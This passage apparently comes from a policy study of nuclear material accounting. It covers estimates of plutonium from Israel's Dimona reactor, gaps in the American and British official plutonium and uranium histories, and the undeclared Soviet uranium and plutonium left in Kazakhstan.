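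There is good evidence that Vanunu was telling the truth. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, and Frank Barnaby, a British nuclear physicist who interviewed him, both found his account convincing, and analysts now broadly accept it as genuine. Barnaby thought the flow rates confirmed the quantities of plutonium, but they do so only if the rate Vanunu gave was right for the whole year. The experts could judge whether a technician who had never worked at Dimona could have known such details, but they had no way to measure the flow.

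### Modelling the reactor with tritium

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, accept most of Vanunu's observations but reject the estimate of 40 kg of plutonium a year. They take 20.9 litres an hour as the normal flow rate, which gives 21 kg a year, and round this down to 20 kg to allow for interruptions.

Their best argument for this rate is the size of the core. The solution Vanunu described contained 0.39 grams of plutonium per kilogram of uranium, so producing 20 kg of plutonium a year required about 51 tonnes of uranium. With three loads a year, the core held about 17 tonnes, twice the original 8.5. Vanunu also described fuel rods two inches (5 cm) thick, while the 1961 visitors had recorded 3.56 cm. The thicker rods, in the same positions, hold almost exactly twice as much uranium. Producing 36 kg a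 year would have required a core of about 31 tonnes, which the vessel could hardly have held.

The rod size and the flow rate both come from Vanunu, but they are separate observations, and he is unlikely to have made them up to fit each other. The buttons then need another explanation. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suggest that Israel was melting down older weapons to make new designs, so some buttons contained plutonium the reactor had made years before. This seems plausible for the buttons, but it does not explain the 35 litres an hour at Unit 14, where the solution still contained the uranium from the fuel. That rate would have to be a temporary peak.

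Simulations showed that the thicker rods would not work with natural uranium and needed fuel enriched to about 0.95 per cent. The reactor also made tritium during Vanunu's time, and offsetting the neutrons lost to lithium required fuel enriched to about 1.5 per cent. The reconstruction has three phases up to 1986:

| Period | Power (megawatts) | Fuel | Plutonium per megawatt-day (g) | Plutonium per year (kg) |
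|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1970 | 39 | Natural uranium | 0.98 | 10 |
| 1971–1976 | 71 | 0.95% uranium-235 | 1.04 | 20 |
| 1977–1986 | 86 | 1.5% uranium-235, with lithium | 0.86 | 20 |

The calculation works backwards from 20 kg of plutonium a year to get powers of 71 and 86 megawatts, so these powers are not independent evidence for that rate. The main outside support is the US officials' figure of 70 megawatts for the early 1970s. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume, without testing, that the cooling system could have handled either power.

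Another weakness is that the reconstruction needs enriched fuel from 1971, while Vanunu dated the start of enrichment at Dimona to between 1979 and 1981. He had no access to the areas where it supposedly took place. One possible source is about 300 kg of weapons-grade uranium that Israel allegedly obtained in the 1960s from NUMEC, a fuel company in Pennsylvania. Diluted with natural uranium, it would have made 115 tonnes of fuel enriched to 0.95 per cent, enough for a little over two years. Reusing uranium from spent fuel would have made the supply last longer, but the gap before 1979 remains a problem.

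The model gives about 56 grams of tritium a year, close to the 55 grams needed to replace radioactive decay in an arsenal of 100 warheads with 10 grams each. Both the number of warheads and the amount in each are assumptions.

### From a yearly rate to a total

The reactor would have made 1,070 kg of plutonium by the end of 2020 if it had produced 20 kg a year without a break. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think this is too high, because Israel probably had enough plutonium by the late 1980s or 1990s and then ran the reactor mainly for tritium. If production halved in 1997, the total is 830 kg, and if it halved in 1987, it is 730 kg. They estimate 830 ± 100 kg but say they cannot assign definitive error bars.

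They describe the halving itself as arbitrary. Their simulations suggest that if Israel left the fuel in the reactor much longer, plutonium production would fall by only 20 to 25 per cent. Applying that reduction from 1987 or 1997 gives a total of about 900 to 975 kg. A larger drop would require the reactor to run at lower power or for fewer days, and they consider it difficult to cut the power much without reducing tritium production. If the reactor has run steadily, the central estimate is therefore probably somewhat low.

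Earlier estimates make different assumptions about power. Glaser and Miller considered five power histories. In one, which they thought highly unlikely, the reactor never exceeded 40 megawatts and made only about 465 kg of plutonium by 2010. The other four, some of which included a period at 140 megawatts, gave 800 ± 125 kg. *Israeli Military Stocks of Fissile Material As of Late 2003*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, assumed 40 megawatts at first and 70 from the mid-1970s, because the institute found the technical case for higher powers hard to confirm. The institute published an updated estimate of the stock in 2015.

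These totals refer to different years. The last column shows what the 2021 reconstruction gives for the same date if production halved in 1997:

| Estimate | Date | Plutonium (kg) | 2021 reconstruction (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Science and International Security | End of 2003 | 580 (510–650) | 660 |
| Glaser and Miller | 2010 | 800 ± 125 | 730 |
| Institute for Science and International Security | End of 2014 | 660 ± 115 | 770 |
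| Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin | End of 2020 | 830 ± 100 | 830 |

The estimates mostly overlap, but they all draw on the same few facts about the reactor, so their agreement adds little confidence. They fall below what Vanunu's figure of 40 kg a year would imply because nobody assumes that rate for the reactor's whole life. If the reactor had made 40 kg a year from 1977 to 1986 alone, the estimated total for 2021 would be 200 kg higher.

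The 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has the latest estimate with an error margin. It gives Israel 870 ± 100 kg of plutonium at the beginning of 2025, or up to 1,150 kg if the reactor made no tritium. These are evidently the 2021 figures with four more years of production added, at 10 and 20 kg a year respectively. The 100 kg margin is more than 12 significant quantities, and the 1,150 kg figure is well outside it.

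The number of warheads is only a weak check on these figures. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) summarises the November 2026 edition of the Nuclear Notebook, a regular survey of the world's arsenals, which estimates that Israel has about 90 warheads. At 5 kg each, they would contain 450 kg, about half the estimated plutonium. The rest could be a reserve or plutonium that Israel never separated from the fuel, or the reactor may have produced less than modelled.

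### New construction at the site

The old reactor was still running in 2021, when a satellite image showed steam from its towers. In June 2026 IPFM still listed Israel among the countries believed to be producing plutonium. The National reports that the reactor is more than 20 years past its design life, and that Israeli officials have allegedly said they want to run it until 2040.

Excavation next to the Dimona reactor began in early 2019. By February 2021 workers had dug a hole about 150 metres long and 60 metres wide, according to an Associated Press report in TRT World's *Israel begins major construction at its Dimona nuclear facility*. Images from July 2025 showed thick concrete walls and what appeared to be several underground floors. The Associated Press consulted seven experts, whose assessments appear in TRT World's *Is Israel quietly expanding its nuclear arsenal?* Three thought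 the site was most likely a new heavy-water reactor, and four thought it might be a reactor or a plant for assembling weapons.

Images from 2026 show a new circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor. The Notebook finds no indication so far that it is connected with a reactor, and suggests that it could be a storage tank. The construction is good evidence that Israel intends to keep the site working, but it adds nothing to what outsiders know about past production.

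### What inspectors could compare with a declaration

If Israel declared its past production, inspectors could begin with documents that Israel does not control, such as the American notes from 1961, any surviving French construction records, and suppliers' accounts. The Jerusalem Post, for example, mentions a Norwegian document on the 1959 sale of 20 tonnes of heavy water to Israel. Vanunu's transcripts would be more useful, because they give plutonium concentrations, flow rates and working periods for 1977 to 1985. If Israel declared 10 kg a year for that period, it would have to explain why even the standard flow he described produced twice as much. Inspectors could also check claims of long shutdowns against archived satellite images of steam from the towers, as at Yongbyon.

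Inspectors could use a uranium material balance to check declared plutonium production. At 0.39 grams of plutonium per kilogram of uranium, each significant quantity of plutonium requires irradiating about 20 tonnes of uranium. Inspectors could ask where that uranium is now, though repeated recycling would make the answer harder to check. The reprocessing waste should also match the declared fuel, which it did not in North Korea. The 2021 images showed two concrete-based pits about two kilometres west of the reactor. Operators often entomb nuclear waste in pits of this kind, so inspectors would presumably want to sample them.

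The strongest physical evidence is probably the aluminium vessel that holds the heavy water. Wattan News Agency's *أسرار ترسانة إسرائيل النووية*, an Arabic summary of the Notebook, states that the vessel is deteriorating and that Israel cannot replace it. If so, the vessel is the original one, and its trace elements should record six decades of neutron exposure. Gasner and Glaser cite errors of 3 to 7 per cent for the graphite method. The method for heavy-water reactors is untested, but if it were as accurate, the error on an estimate of 870 kg would be about 26 to 61 kg, compared with 100 kg today.

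But a neutron count alone would not show how much plutonium Dimona made, even leaving aside the neutrons that went into tritium. In the 2021 reconstruction, fuel left the reactor after three months with 0.39 grams of plutonium per kilogram, both before and after the change to thicker rods. The vessel would therefore have received roughly the same number of neutrons each year, while plutonium production doubled because the core held twice as much uranium. To convert the neutron count into kilograms of plutonium, inspectors would need to know when the rods changed, either from fuel fabrication records or from old rods still on site.

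## The United States and Britain: official histories and the material they could not account for

Outside analysts can estimate Israel's plutonium only to within about 100 kg. The American and British governments had their own records, staff and plants, yet when they added up their past production they still found gaps of hundreds of kilograms, or even tonnes. Neither is known to have wanted to deceive. But the NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, so no inspector has had to verify what the two governments published.

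### American plutonium

In February 1996 the US Department of Energy published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, the first full account of US plutonium, covering 1944 to September 1994. An update, *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), extended the account by fifteen years.

| Plutonium (tonnes) | To September 1994 | To September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 103.4 | 103.4 |
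| Research reactors | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| From foreign countries | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| From US industry | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Total acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Nuclear tests and wartime use | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Fission and transmutation in reactors | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Radioactive decay | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sent abroad or to US industry | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total removed | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
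| Inventory difference | −2.8 | −2.4 |
| Stock on hand | 99.5 | 95.4 |

The 1996 edition includes the 2.8-tonne difference in its total of 12.0 tonnes removed. The difference was equal to 350 significant quantities, or 2.7 per cent of production. By 2009 it had fallen to 300 significant quantities, or 2.3 per cent.

The department lists the causes in *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 history. Most are poor measurements of plutonium stuck in pipes and ducts, plutonium in waste, and materials whose composition varied too much for the instruments. The rest are unmeasured spills and errors in recording, reporting and rounding. About 68 per cent of the difference, or 1.9 tonnes, arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were cruder and the codes that predicted a reactor's output were less accurate. The sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences, which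 the department takes as a sign that measurement was to blame. That is reasonable, although theft would also have been easiest to hide at those sites.

### How 2.8 tonnes became 2.4

The best evidence for the official explanation came from emptying the plants. Workers recovered about 0.3 tonnes at Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made plutonium weapon parts, and about 0.1 tonnes at Hanford. The accounts had listed this plutonium, about 50 significant quantities in total, as missing.

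Buried waste may explain more of the unaccounted-for plutonium. Rocky Flats recorded 332.5 kg of plutonium in the waste it sent to Idaho between 1954 and 1970. A later joint study by the two sites put the amount at 1,101.2 kg. The figures differ because staff in the 1950s and 1960s could not measure the contents of waste containers well. The study raised the figure for 1958 from 4.5 to 54.1 kg and the figure for 1966 from 31.9 to 153.2 kg, but lowered those for 1967 and 1968.

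The extra 769 kg of plutonium would account for most of the 0.9 tonnes still missing at Rocky Flats. The U.S. Department of Energy acknowledges this but did not revise its national inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes. The correction would reduce that figure to about 1.6 tonnes, or some 200 significant quantities.

The study gave the higher waste figure in August 1995, six months before the 1996 history appeared with the lower one. It relied on Rocky Flats information and later calculations at Idaho, not on new measurements of the buried waste. Anyone re-estimating the Rocky Flats waste probably knew roughly what the answer should be, unlike the PNNL team at Trawsfynydd, so the close match is weaker evidence.

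At Hanford, the Department of Energy raised its estimate of the plutonium in the high-level waste tanks by 380 kg after better sampling and modelling. It suspects that this increase is linked to the 1.1 tonnes still unaccounted for at the site, but has not subtracted the 380 kg from that figure.

The production figure is also uncertain. Operators first calculated how much plutonium a reactor had made and later measured how much the separation plant recovered. According to notes to the 1996 history, the U.S. Department of Energy adjusted earlier years' production to reflect the difference between the two. If plutonium disappeared before the separation plant measured it, the loss could therefore have lowered the recorded production without appearing as an inventory difference.

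Graphite samples could test this, and Wood and colleagues expect them to give a more accurate figure than the official American production estimate. But World Nuclear News' *US details plutonium stocks* gives Hanford's output as 67.4 tonnes, so a 2 per cent error would be about 1.3 tonnes, more than Hanford's inventory difference.

### American highly enriched uranium

The department also compiled a history of HEU from 1945 to September 1996. It became public after the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, requested it in 2006 under the Freedom of Information Act. The released copy has "draft" on every page and several deleted entries. The main balance, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, counts only the uranium-235:

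| Uranium-235 in HEU | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Production in enrichment plants | 859.2 |
| Production by blending | 0.3 |
| From foreign countries | 4.9 |
| Total acquired | 864.4 |
| Fed back into enrichment plants | 114.2 |
| Fission and transmutation in reactors | 56.2 |
| Tests, wartime use and naval reactors | 31.9 |
| Discarded as waste | 4.9 |
| Exports for peaceful uses | 18.6 |
| Military transfers to Britain | deleted |
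| Diluted to LEU | 1.5 |
| Inventory difference | 3.2 |
| Stock on hand | 620.3 |

The total removed is also missing, but readers can recover some of what was deleted. The summary table omits the 31.9 tonnes, for example, but a later chapter gives the figure. Subtracting all the published removals and the stock from the total acquired leaves 13.6 tonnes, which must equal the military transfers to Britain minus whatever the United States acquired through classified transactions.

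The inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes is 128 significant quantities, but only about 0.4 per cent of production. It excludes the differences inside the gaseous diffusion cascades, which the department reports separately. Most of the uranium in a cascade is enriched to far below 20 per cent, and the department saw no practical way to work out how much of the difference was HEU.

The department's calculated and actual stocks are both 620.3 tonnes. This is less of a success than the department claims, because the calculation counts the inventory difference as a removal, and the books are corrected to the measured stock at each inventory. The same calculation for total uranium gave 731.1 tonnes, against an actual stock of 740.7 tonnes.

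There was 9.6 tonnes more HEU than the records accounted for. The department attributes this to missing records from before 1976 at the Y-12 Plant in Tennessee, where staff mixed HEU with less enriched uranium to make a larger amount of HEU. It considers the effect on the uranium-235 balance minimal, and as a percentage it is. But 9.6 tonnes of natural uranium contains 68 kg of uranium-235, nearly three significant quantities. If the added uranium had been enriched to 3 per cent, it would have contained 288 kg, or more than eleven significant quantities.

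The 3.2 tonnes is also a net figure. The U.S. Department of Energy's site tables show an apparent loss of 1,017 kg at Y-12 and an apparent gain of 422 kg at the Savannah River Site. The government sites together had apparent losses of about 2,050 kg and apparent gains of about 440 kg. Savannah River cannot have created uranium-235, so its apparent gain shows how large errors in the records could be, even where theft would not explain the discrepancy.

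Later checks changed some of the figures considerably. In 1994 the U.S. Department of Energy announced that it had produced 994 tonnes of HEU, which the history revised to 1,045.4 tonnes. The history also corrected the inventory difference at the Oak Ridge diffusion plant from a gain of 43 kg of uranium-235 to a loss of 113 kg. The earlier figure covered only 1987 but had been published as the total for the plant's whole life.

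Incomplete records were part of the problem. Staff recorded hundreds of thousands of transactions a year, but many records from before 1969, when the accounting system was first automated, survive only as summaries. Some sites did not keep detailed records that distinguished highly enriched uranium from low-enriched uranium.

### Britain: more plutonium than the records show

Britain published a plutonium history in April 2000. *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, by the UK Ministry of Defence, covers only what entered and left Aldermaston, the site that makes Britain's warhead components, up to March 1999. The balance was:

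- 16.83 tonnes acquired, of which 0.37 tonnes came from sites that the records do not identify
- 13.61 tonnes removed, including about 7.5 tonnes sent to other British sites, 5.4 tonnes bartered to the United States, 0.5 tonnes in other transfers there, 0.2 tonnes used in tests and 0.1 tonnes in waste
- 3.51 tonnes in stock.

The removals and the stock add up to 17.12 tonnes, which is 0.29 tonnes more than Aldermaston's recorded acquisitions. The surplus is 36 significant quantities, or 1.7 per cent of acquisitions. The ministry was confident in its stock figure, which it had audited by modern methods, and blamed incomplete records from the 1950s and early 1960s. Staff had destroyed the original transfer documents from Sellafield, the site that separated most of the plutonium, although Sellafield's annual accounts survived. Britain also did not routinely total its discrepancies in those years.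 According to Hansard (1981), a minister told Parliament that the concept of material unaccounted for did not enter British nuclear accounting until April 1970.

The ministry did not try to trace plutonium from the reactors through reprocessing. It had seen some of the reactor discharge records but could not say whether all had survived, and the reprocessing records were not detailed enough. The British figure of 1.7 per cent is therefore not comparable with the American 2.7 per cent, which includes losses at the production plants.

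The British surplus is as worrying as a shortfall when judging whether a declaration is complete, even though nothing is missing. It suggests that at least 0.29 tonnes reached Aldermaston without leaving a usable record, unless the records overstate what left. If Britain had secretly set that amount aside and declared 3.22 tonnes, its declared stock would have matched its records exactly.

The ministry followed with an HEU history in 2006. Wood and colleagues report that it gave a balance of 21.64 tonnes and a discrepancy of 0.22 tonnes, or about 1 per cent. If the material was weapons-grade, the discrepancy is about eight significant quantities. Comparing such figures requires checking the sign convention, because a plus means an apparent loss in the American HEU history but an apparent gain in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25*.

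### What outsiders can check

Analysts can check some entries against records kept by others. The American HEU history reports that the United States received 5,366 kg of plutonium from Britain under the barter, in exchange for 7.5 tonnes of HEU and 6.7 kg of tritium. The British figure for the plutonium, 5.4 tonnes, agrees. However, the two governments had cleared the release of this information with each other, so the figures may share one source.

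The 1996 history also breaks down civilian plutonium exports by country, including 114 kg to Japan and about 575 kg to five countries of the European Atomic Energy Community. These figures could be checked against the governments' own records, and the exports came under international safeguards. The breakdown adds up to about 750 kg, in line with the 0.7 tonnes that the 1996 history gives for exports. The 2012 update appears to have swapped exports with transfers to American industry, since it gives 0.1 tonnes for exports and 0.7 tonnes for transfers.

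Waste is the most promising subject for an independent check, because environmental agencies and clean-up contractors measure it for reasons unrelated to weapons accounting. *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, from the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, used such data for a preliminary estimate that American weapons plants discarded 12.7 tonnes of plutonium from 1944 to 2009. The official figure at the time was 3.4 tonnes. The department's 2012 estimate of the plutonium in waste is 9.7 tonnes, much closer to the institute's.

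The balance to 2009 lists 7.8 tonnes of plutonium as discarded, and adding the whole inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes gives only 10.2. If the outside estimate of plutonium in waste is right, the United States must have made another 2.5 tonnes that it never recorded as production. The estimate may instead be too high, and the department warns that its own waste figures have a wide margin of uncertainty. Either way, an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes does not mean that the account is accurate to 2.4 tonnes, since larger errors in production and waste can offset each other. Wood and colleagues point out that the American HEU history gives production to five significant figures but does not estimate its accuracy.

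Outsiders cannot check some other entries. The 1996 history omits Department of Defense losses and plutonium sent abroad under military agreements, except for their net effect on the line for classified transactions and rounding. It also gives a single figure, 3.4 tonnes, for all nuclear tests and wartime use. Overstating that figure by 3 per cent would hide about 100 kg, or 13 significant quantities, from anyone outside the government.

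Governments can also restrict access to the underlying papers. Declassified UK, a British news site, reports that the Ministry of Defence withdrew about 100,000 historical files on radioactive material from public view for review, and that about 67,000 had been returned by 2021.

### Why a gap is not evidence of diversion, or against it

An inventory difference proves little by itself, as the American commercial plants show. Israel allegedly obtained about 300 kg of weapons-grade uranium from NUMEC. The HEU history reports an inventory difference of 345 kg of uranium-235 for NUMEC, the largest of any commercial site, and 269 kg of it dates from before 1968. That is about what one would expect if the allegation were true.

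But Nuclear Fuel Services had a difference of 325 kg, and Texas Instruments had 135 kg before 1968. The table does not show how much uranium each plant had processed or how much remained in its equipment and waste, and both figures are needed to judge whether NUMEC's losses were abnormal. The controls of the time do not settle the question either. The U.S. Department of Energy explains that the Atomic Energy Commission relied on financial liability and criminal penalties to protect material at private plants, and issued specific accounting rules for them only in 1967.

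Some of the missing material turns up later. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that workers dismantling an old fuel plant at Dounreay in Scotland found 2.29 kg of HEU, some of it trapped in ventilation ducts and equipment. Such finds make an innocent explanation more likely for the rest, but they cannot rule out theft. Eight kilograms is only 0.3 per cent of the 2.4 tonnes of plutonium still missing in the American account. The department concedes that it would not be prudent to rule out theft as the cause of a small difference. It replies that investigators compare each difference with security records, and that a difference is less likely to be malicious if they find no sign of a breach. This argument depends on how good security was at the time, and most of the plutonium difference is from before the late 1960s.

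Security records do not help an outsider who worries that the state itself is hiding material. A government that wanted to keep a secret stock would write every entry in the balance. It could record the material as waste, as used in tests or as an inventory difference, or it could reduce the production figure and show no difference at all. A history with a large unexplained gap may even be more credible than one without, because decades of real measurements do not add up exactly.

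In *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the ministry's summary of the plutonium review, the British government doubted that any of the states concerned could ever account for all their fissile material without possibility of error. It still thought the exercise showed that the declared stocks were consistent with declared past production, and that it was a sign of good faith.

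The American and British histories give later inspectors a fixed set of numbers to test, which matters if a treaty ever needs a baseline, and they make it harder for either government to change its account. They do not amount to verification, and outsiders have examined neither as closely as they examined South Africa's much smaller discrepancy.

### The states that have published nothing comparable

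The department hoped that its 1996 history would encourage other countries to release similar data, but only Britain did. Wood and colleagues found in 2014 that Russia, China and France had published no history of their military production, though France does report its civilian HEU to the IAEA. India, Pakistan and Israel have published no such history either, and North Korea's 2008 declaration is not public.

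None of the seven seems to have published such a history since 2020. The American plutonium balance stops in 2009 and the HEU balance in 1996. But the White House released a newer HEU total in 2016, according to VOA News' *US Releases Uranium Inventory Information* (2016). The stock was 585.6 tonnes in September 2013, down from 740.7 in 1996.

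## Kazakhstan: Soviet nuclear material that no declaration listed

The American and British governments could not account for all their nuclear material, but they knew which plants and stores they owned. When Kazakhstan became independent in December 1991, it had 1,410 Soviet nuclear warheads, a large nuclear fuel factory and the main Soviet test site on its territory. The people who knew most about these places worked for Moscow, and many soon left. Kazakh officials found about 600 kg of HEU at the factory. The Soviet Union had also abandoned perhaps 200 kg of plutonium at the test site, and Kazakhstan could not have declared it accurately even if it had wanted to.

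### The uranium at Ulba

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, opened in 1949 and was called "Mailbox 10" until 1967. Two IAEA officials wrote in 2005 that the plant made the uranium pellets for half the fuel of Soviet-designed reactors. It also made HEU fuel for the secret Alfa submarines, and reportedly stopped working with HEU in the 1980s. Laumulin (1995) reports in *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* that the leftover HEU had been there since at least 1976.

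Kazakh officials found the HEU in 1992 while surveying what the Soviet Union had left behind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995). The plant's director, Vitaly Mette, already knew about it. Andy Weber, an American diplomat, told Statecraft it took him many months to get usable information from Mette. The amount was given in a note in December 1993, the month Kazakhstan's parliament voted to join the NPT. According to War on the Rocks, the note read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos".

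If the IAEA had required an initial report from Kazakhstan in January 1992, the government could in good faith have left out enough HEU for twenty weapons.

### What Moscow thought was there

Asking Moscow might not have given Kazakhstan a complete account. Laumulin reports that Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy (Minatom) expected only 167 kg of beryllium alloy and 27.5 kg of uranium-235 in dioxide powder at Ulba. The plant's beryllium materials were between about 8 and 28 per cent uranium, so 167 kg of alloy would have contained at most 42 kg of uranium-235. Adding the powder brings the total to about 70 kg, an eighth of the 558 kg that Laumulin says the United States removed. A declaration based on Minatom's figures would have omitted nearly 20 significant quantities.

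It is unclear whether these figures came from Minatom's real records. Laumulin suspects that Moscow was trying to save face. In November 1994 a ministry spokesman claimed in The Moscow Times' *Experts* that Minatom had known of the uranium "since the collapse of the Soviet Union", and denied that it was weapons-grade. Mette, by then deputy prime minister, also said that Russia had known everything, according to NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*.

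By contrast, first contacts at Minatom in early 1994 led many American officials to believe that the ministry had forgotten the uranium. One low-level official there asked for a share of the proceeds. Russia also declined to buy the material, calling it nuclear waste. It seems more likely that the ministry had forgotten, because it would probably have wanted the material back if it had known that half a tonne of HEU was in a foreign country. But the spokesman and Mette both had reasons to say what they said, and no published document settles the question.

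### Repacking and measuring the uranium

The plant had its own list, which gave the enrichment and uranium content of each can of HEU. In March 1994 Weber and Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge, took eight samples. *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1994) reports an average enrichment of 89.62 per cent, which agreed with the plant's list to within 0.7 percentage points.

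The uranium content agreed less well. Of the six samples that contained beryllium, five had between 1 and 7 per cent less uranium than the plant's list gave. The sixth, a powder, was 26.25 per cent uranium, compared with 18.3 per cent on the list. If that sample was typical of its can, the can held over 40 per cent more uranium than the plant had recorded. Eight samples from about a thousand containers could confirm the kind of material at the plant but were too few to establish the quantity.

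Project Sapphire, the operation to remove the uranium, began that October. According to the declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a team of 31 Americans repacked the contents of 1,032 containers into 448 shipping drums in four weeks. The material weighed about 2,200 kg and included metal, oxide pellets, beryllium alloy rods, contaminated graphite and production residues. Two transport aircraft flew it out on 20 and 21 November, and it went into storage at Oak Ridge.

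William Potter, an American non-proliferation specialist who interviewed participants, wrote in Transitions in 1995 that the team had removed more than the declared inventory. The size of the surplus is hard to establish, because the published totals disagree and mix up uranium with uranium-235:

| Source | Published amount | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Mette's note, December 1993 | 600 kg, "U235, 90 percent" | 540 to 600 |
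| After-action report | about 600 kg of uranium-235 | about 600 |
| Laumulin | 558 kg of uranium-235 | 558 |
| NTI | 581 kg of HEU | about 520 |

The totals differ by up to about 80 kg of uranium-235, or three significant quantities. A surplus of 4 per cent over the plant's list would have been about one significant quantity. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the list with the final measurements at Oak Ridge. Label errors like the one Gift found could explain a surplus even if nobody had hidden anything.

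### The plutonium at Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk. *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013) explains why some of them left usable plutonium behind. A full nuclear explosion consumes only part of its plutonium, but it mixes the rest with tonnes of rock, so recovering it would be very difficult. The Soviet Union also ran experiments with little or no nuclear explosion. Some were safety tests that simulated accidents. In others, called hydronuclear tests, conventional explosives crushed a small amount of plutonium or HEU. These experiments, and tests that failed, left recoverable material in tunnels, bore holes and steel vessels.

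An accountant would probably have recorded this plutonium as used in tests and removed it from the stock, as the American plutonium history does.

The usual estimate is 440 pounds (about 200 kg). Knight Science Journalism, summarising a *Washington Post* article, traces it to a report by an official of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The World (2013) gives more than 400 pounds. These figures probably share a source, and neither comes with a margin of error. At 200 kg, the site held 25 significant quantities.

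Kazakhstan did not know this at first. Hecker (2023), who directed Los Alamos until 1997, recalls asking Kairat Kadyrzhanov, the head of a Kazakh nuclear institute, about the site in January 1998. Kadyrzhanov said they knew very little because the Russian experts had left suddenly and had provided little information since. Hecker writes that only the Russian scientists who had done the experiments knew what they had done and where.

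The Russians were reluctant to help. In November 1997 Hecker raised the subject with Rady Ilkaev, who headed one of Russia's weapons laboratories. Ilkaev answered that nothing at the site was a weapons concern and that the Russians would not go back. He mentioned Maralinga in Australia, where Britain had paid large sums to clean up after its tests, and said Russia could not afford to do the same. He changed his mind in July 1998, when Hecker showed him photographs of kilometre-long trenches that thieves had dug with industrial machinery to steal copper cable.

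### Thirteen years of secrecy

Russia, Kazakhstan and the United States began working together at the site in 1999. Harrell and Hoffman write that Kazakhstan had a legal obligation to declare all the fissile material on its territory, but the three countries decided not to notify the IAEA formally. They feared that leaks from the agency would expose the operation.

The fear of theft was reasonable, because scavengers came within yards of unguarded plutonium and twice broke into the vessels, although there is no evidence that they took any. An entry in an IAEA inventory might have shown a thief where to dig. But the decision to keep the plutonium from inspectors also turned a gap in Kazakhstan's declaration that had begun in ignorance into a deliberate one. Kazakhstan was still keeping this plutonium from inspectors when it signed an additional protocol in February 2004.

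The three presidents announced the project in March 2012, and the work ended that October. It had taken 17 years, counting American preparations, and cost $150 million. Workers had filled parts of the tunnels and bore holes with a special concrete. *Plutonium Mountain* (2013), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, names three separate operations, Groundhog, Matchbox and Nomad. The blogger had previously known only of Groundhog.

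The concrete makes theft much harder, but it also makes the 200 kg estimate hard to improve. The IAEA could have ended safeguards on the plutonium as unrecoverable, but only if it had known about the material. In 2013 Harrell and Hoffman were still unsure whether the plutonium could safely stay there forever.

The site may contain other material. Laumulin describes a nuclear charge that had been in a shaft since May 1991. In May 1995 workers destroyed its chemical explosive but left the nuclear material deep underground. Some Kazakh experts believed other shafts also held unexploded charges, but Laumulin gives no evidence for this.

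### How Soviet plants kept their books

Western accounts attribute many of these gaps to the way Soviet plants recorded nuclear material. The usual explanation is that plants balanced their books against the production plan instead of a physical count, that the rules allowed a fixed percentage for losses, and that managers kept unrecorded reserves to cover bad years.

In a made-up example, a plant receives 100 kg of HEU and is allowed to lose 3 per cent, so it owes 97 kg of product. In a good year it loses only 1 kg, and the manager ships 97 kg and puts the remaining 2 kg in a cupboard. In a bad year it loses 5 kg, and the manager makes up the difference from the cupboard. The books balance in both years, showing 100 kg received, 97 kg shipped and 3 kg lost. A run of good years would build up a stock that no document mentions. The large inventory differences in the American accounts at least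 showed that something was wrong, whereas this method hides both surpluses and shortfalls.

The evidence for the three practices is uneven. The best-known example of a loss allowance going wrong is a 1992 theft at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. An engineer stole about 1.5 kg of HEU in small portions that stayed within the permitted losses. The police caught him by chance.

Official evidence also suggests that physical counts were rare. The Moscow Times quotes a May 1994 report by Gosatomnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, as saying that Russia had "no state system of control and accounting" for nuclear materials. John Large, the British nuclear expert who cited the report, said it dated the last Soviet inventory to the 1970s. At Ulba, according to NTI, staff recorded quantities by hand in books.

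The claim about unrecorded reserves is more general. Large said weapons plants rejected components that did not meet specifications, which left big stocks at or near the factories. Vladimir Kuznetsov, a former chief inspector at Gosatomnadzor, also thought some high-grade material might remain in the former republics, but expected the quantities to be small. In The Foreign Service Journal (2007), Laura Holgate, who had managed American threat reduction programmes, said that in some Russian facilities "they don't even know what they have". None of these statements identifies a particular reserve or gives an amount.

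Ulba fits this explanation only partly. Its HEU was in numbered cans on a list, so it was not a secret reserve, even if the ministry had lost track of it. Only the surplus Potter reported could have come from the practices described above, and ordinary measurement error would explain it just as well.

### Kazakhstan's initial report

There seems to be no public account of how Kazakhstan compiled its initial report or how the IAEA checked it. The two IAEA officials wrote that the safeguards agreement came into force in 1994, but the agency's list of agreements gives 11 August 1995, which is probably right. If so, the report described Kazakhstan's stock as of 31 August 1995, nine months after the Ulba HEU had left, and Kazakhstan never had to list that HEU.

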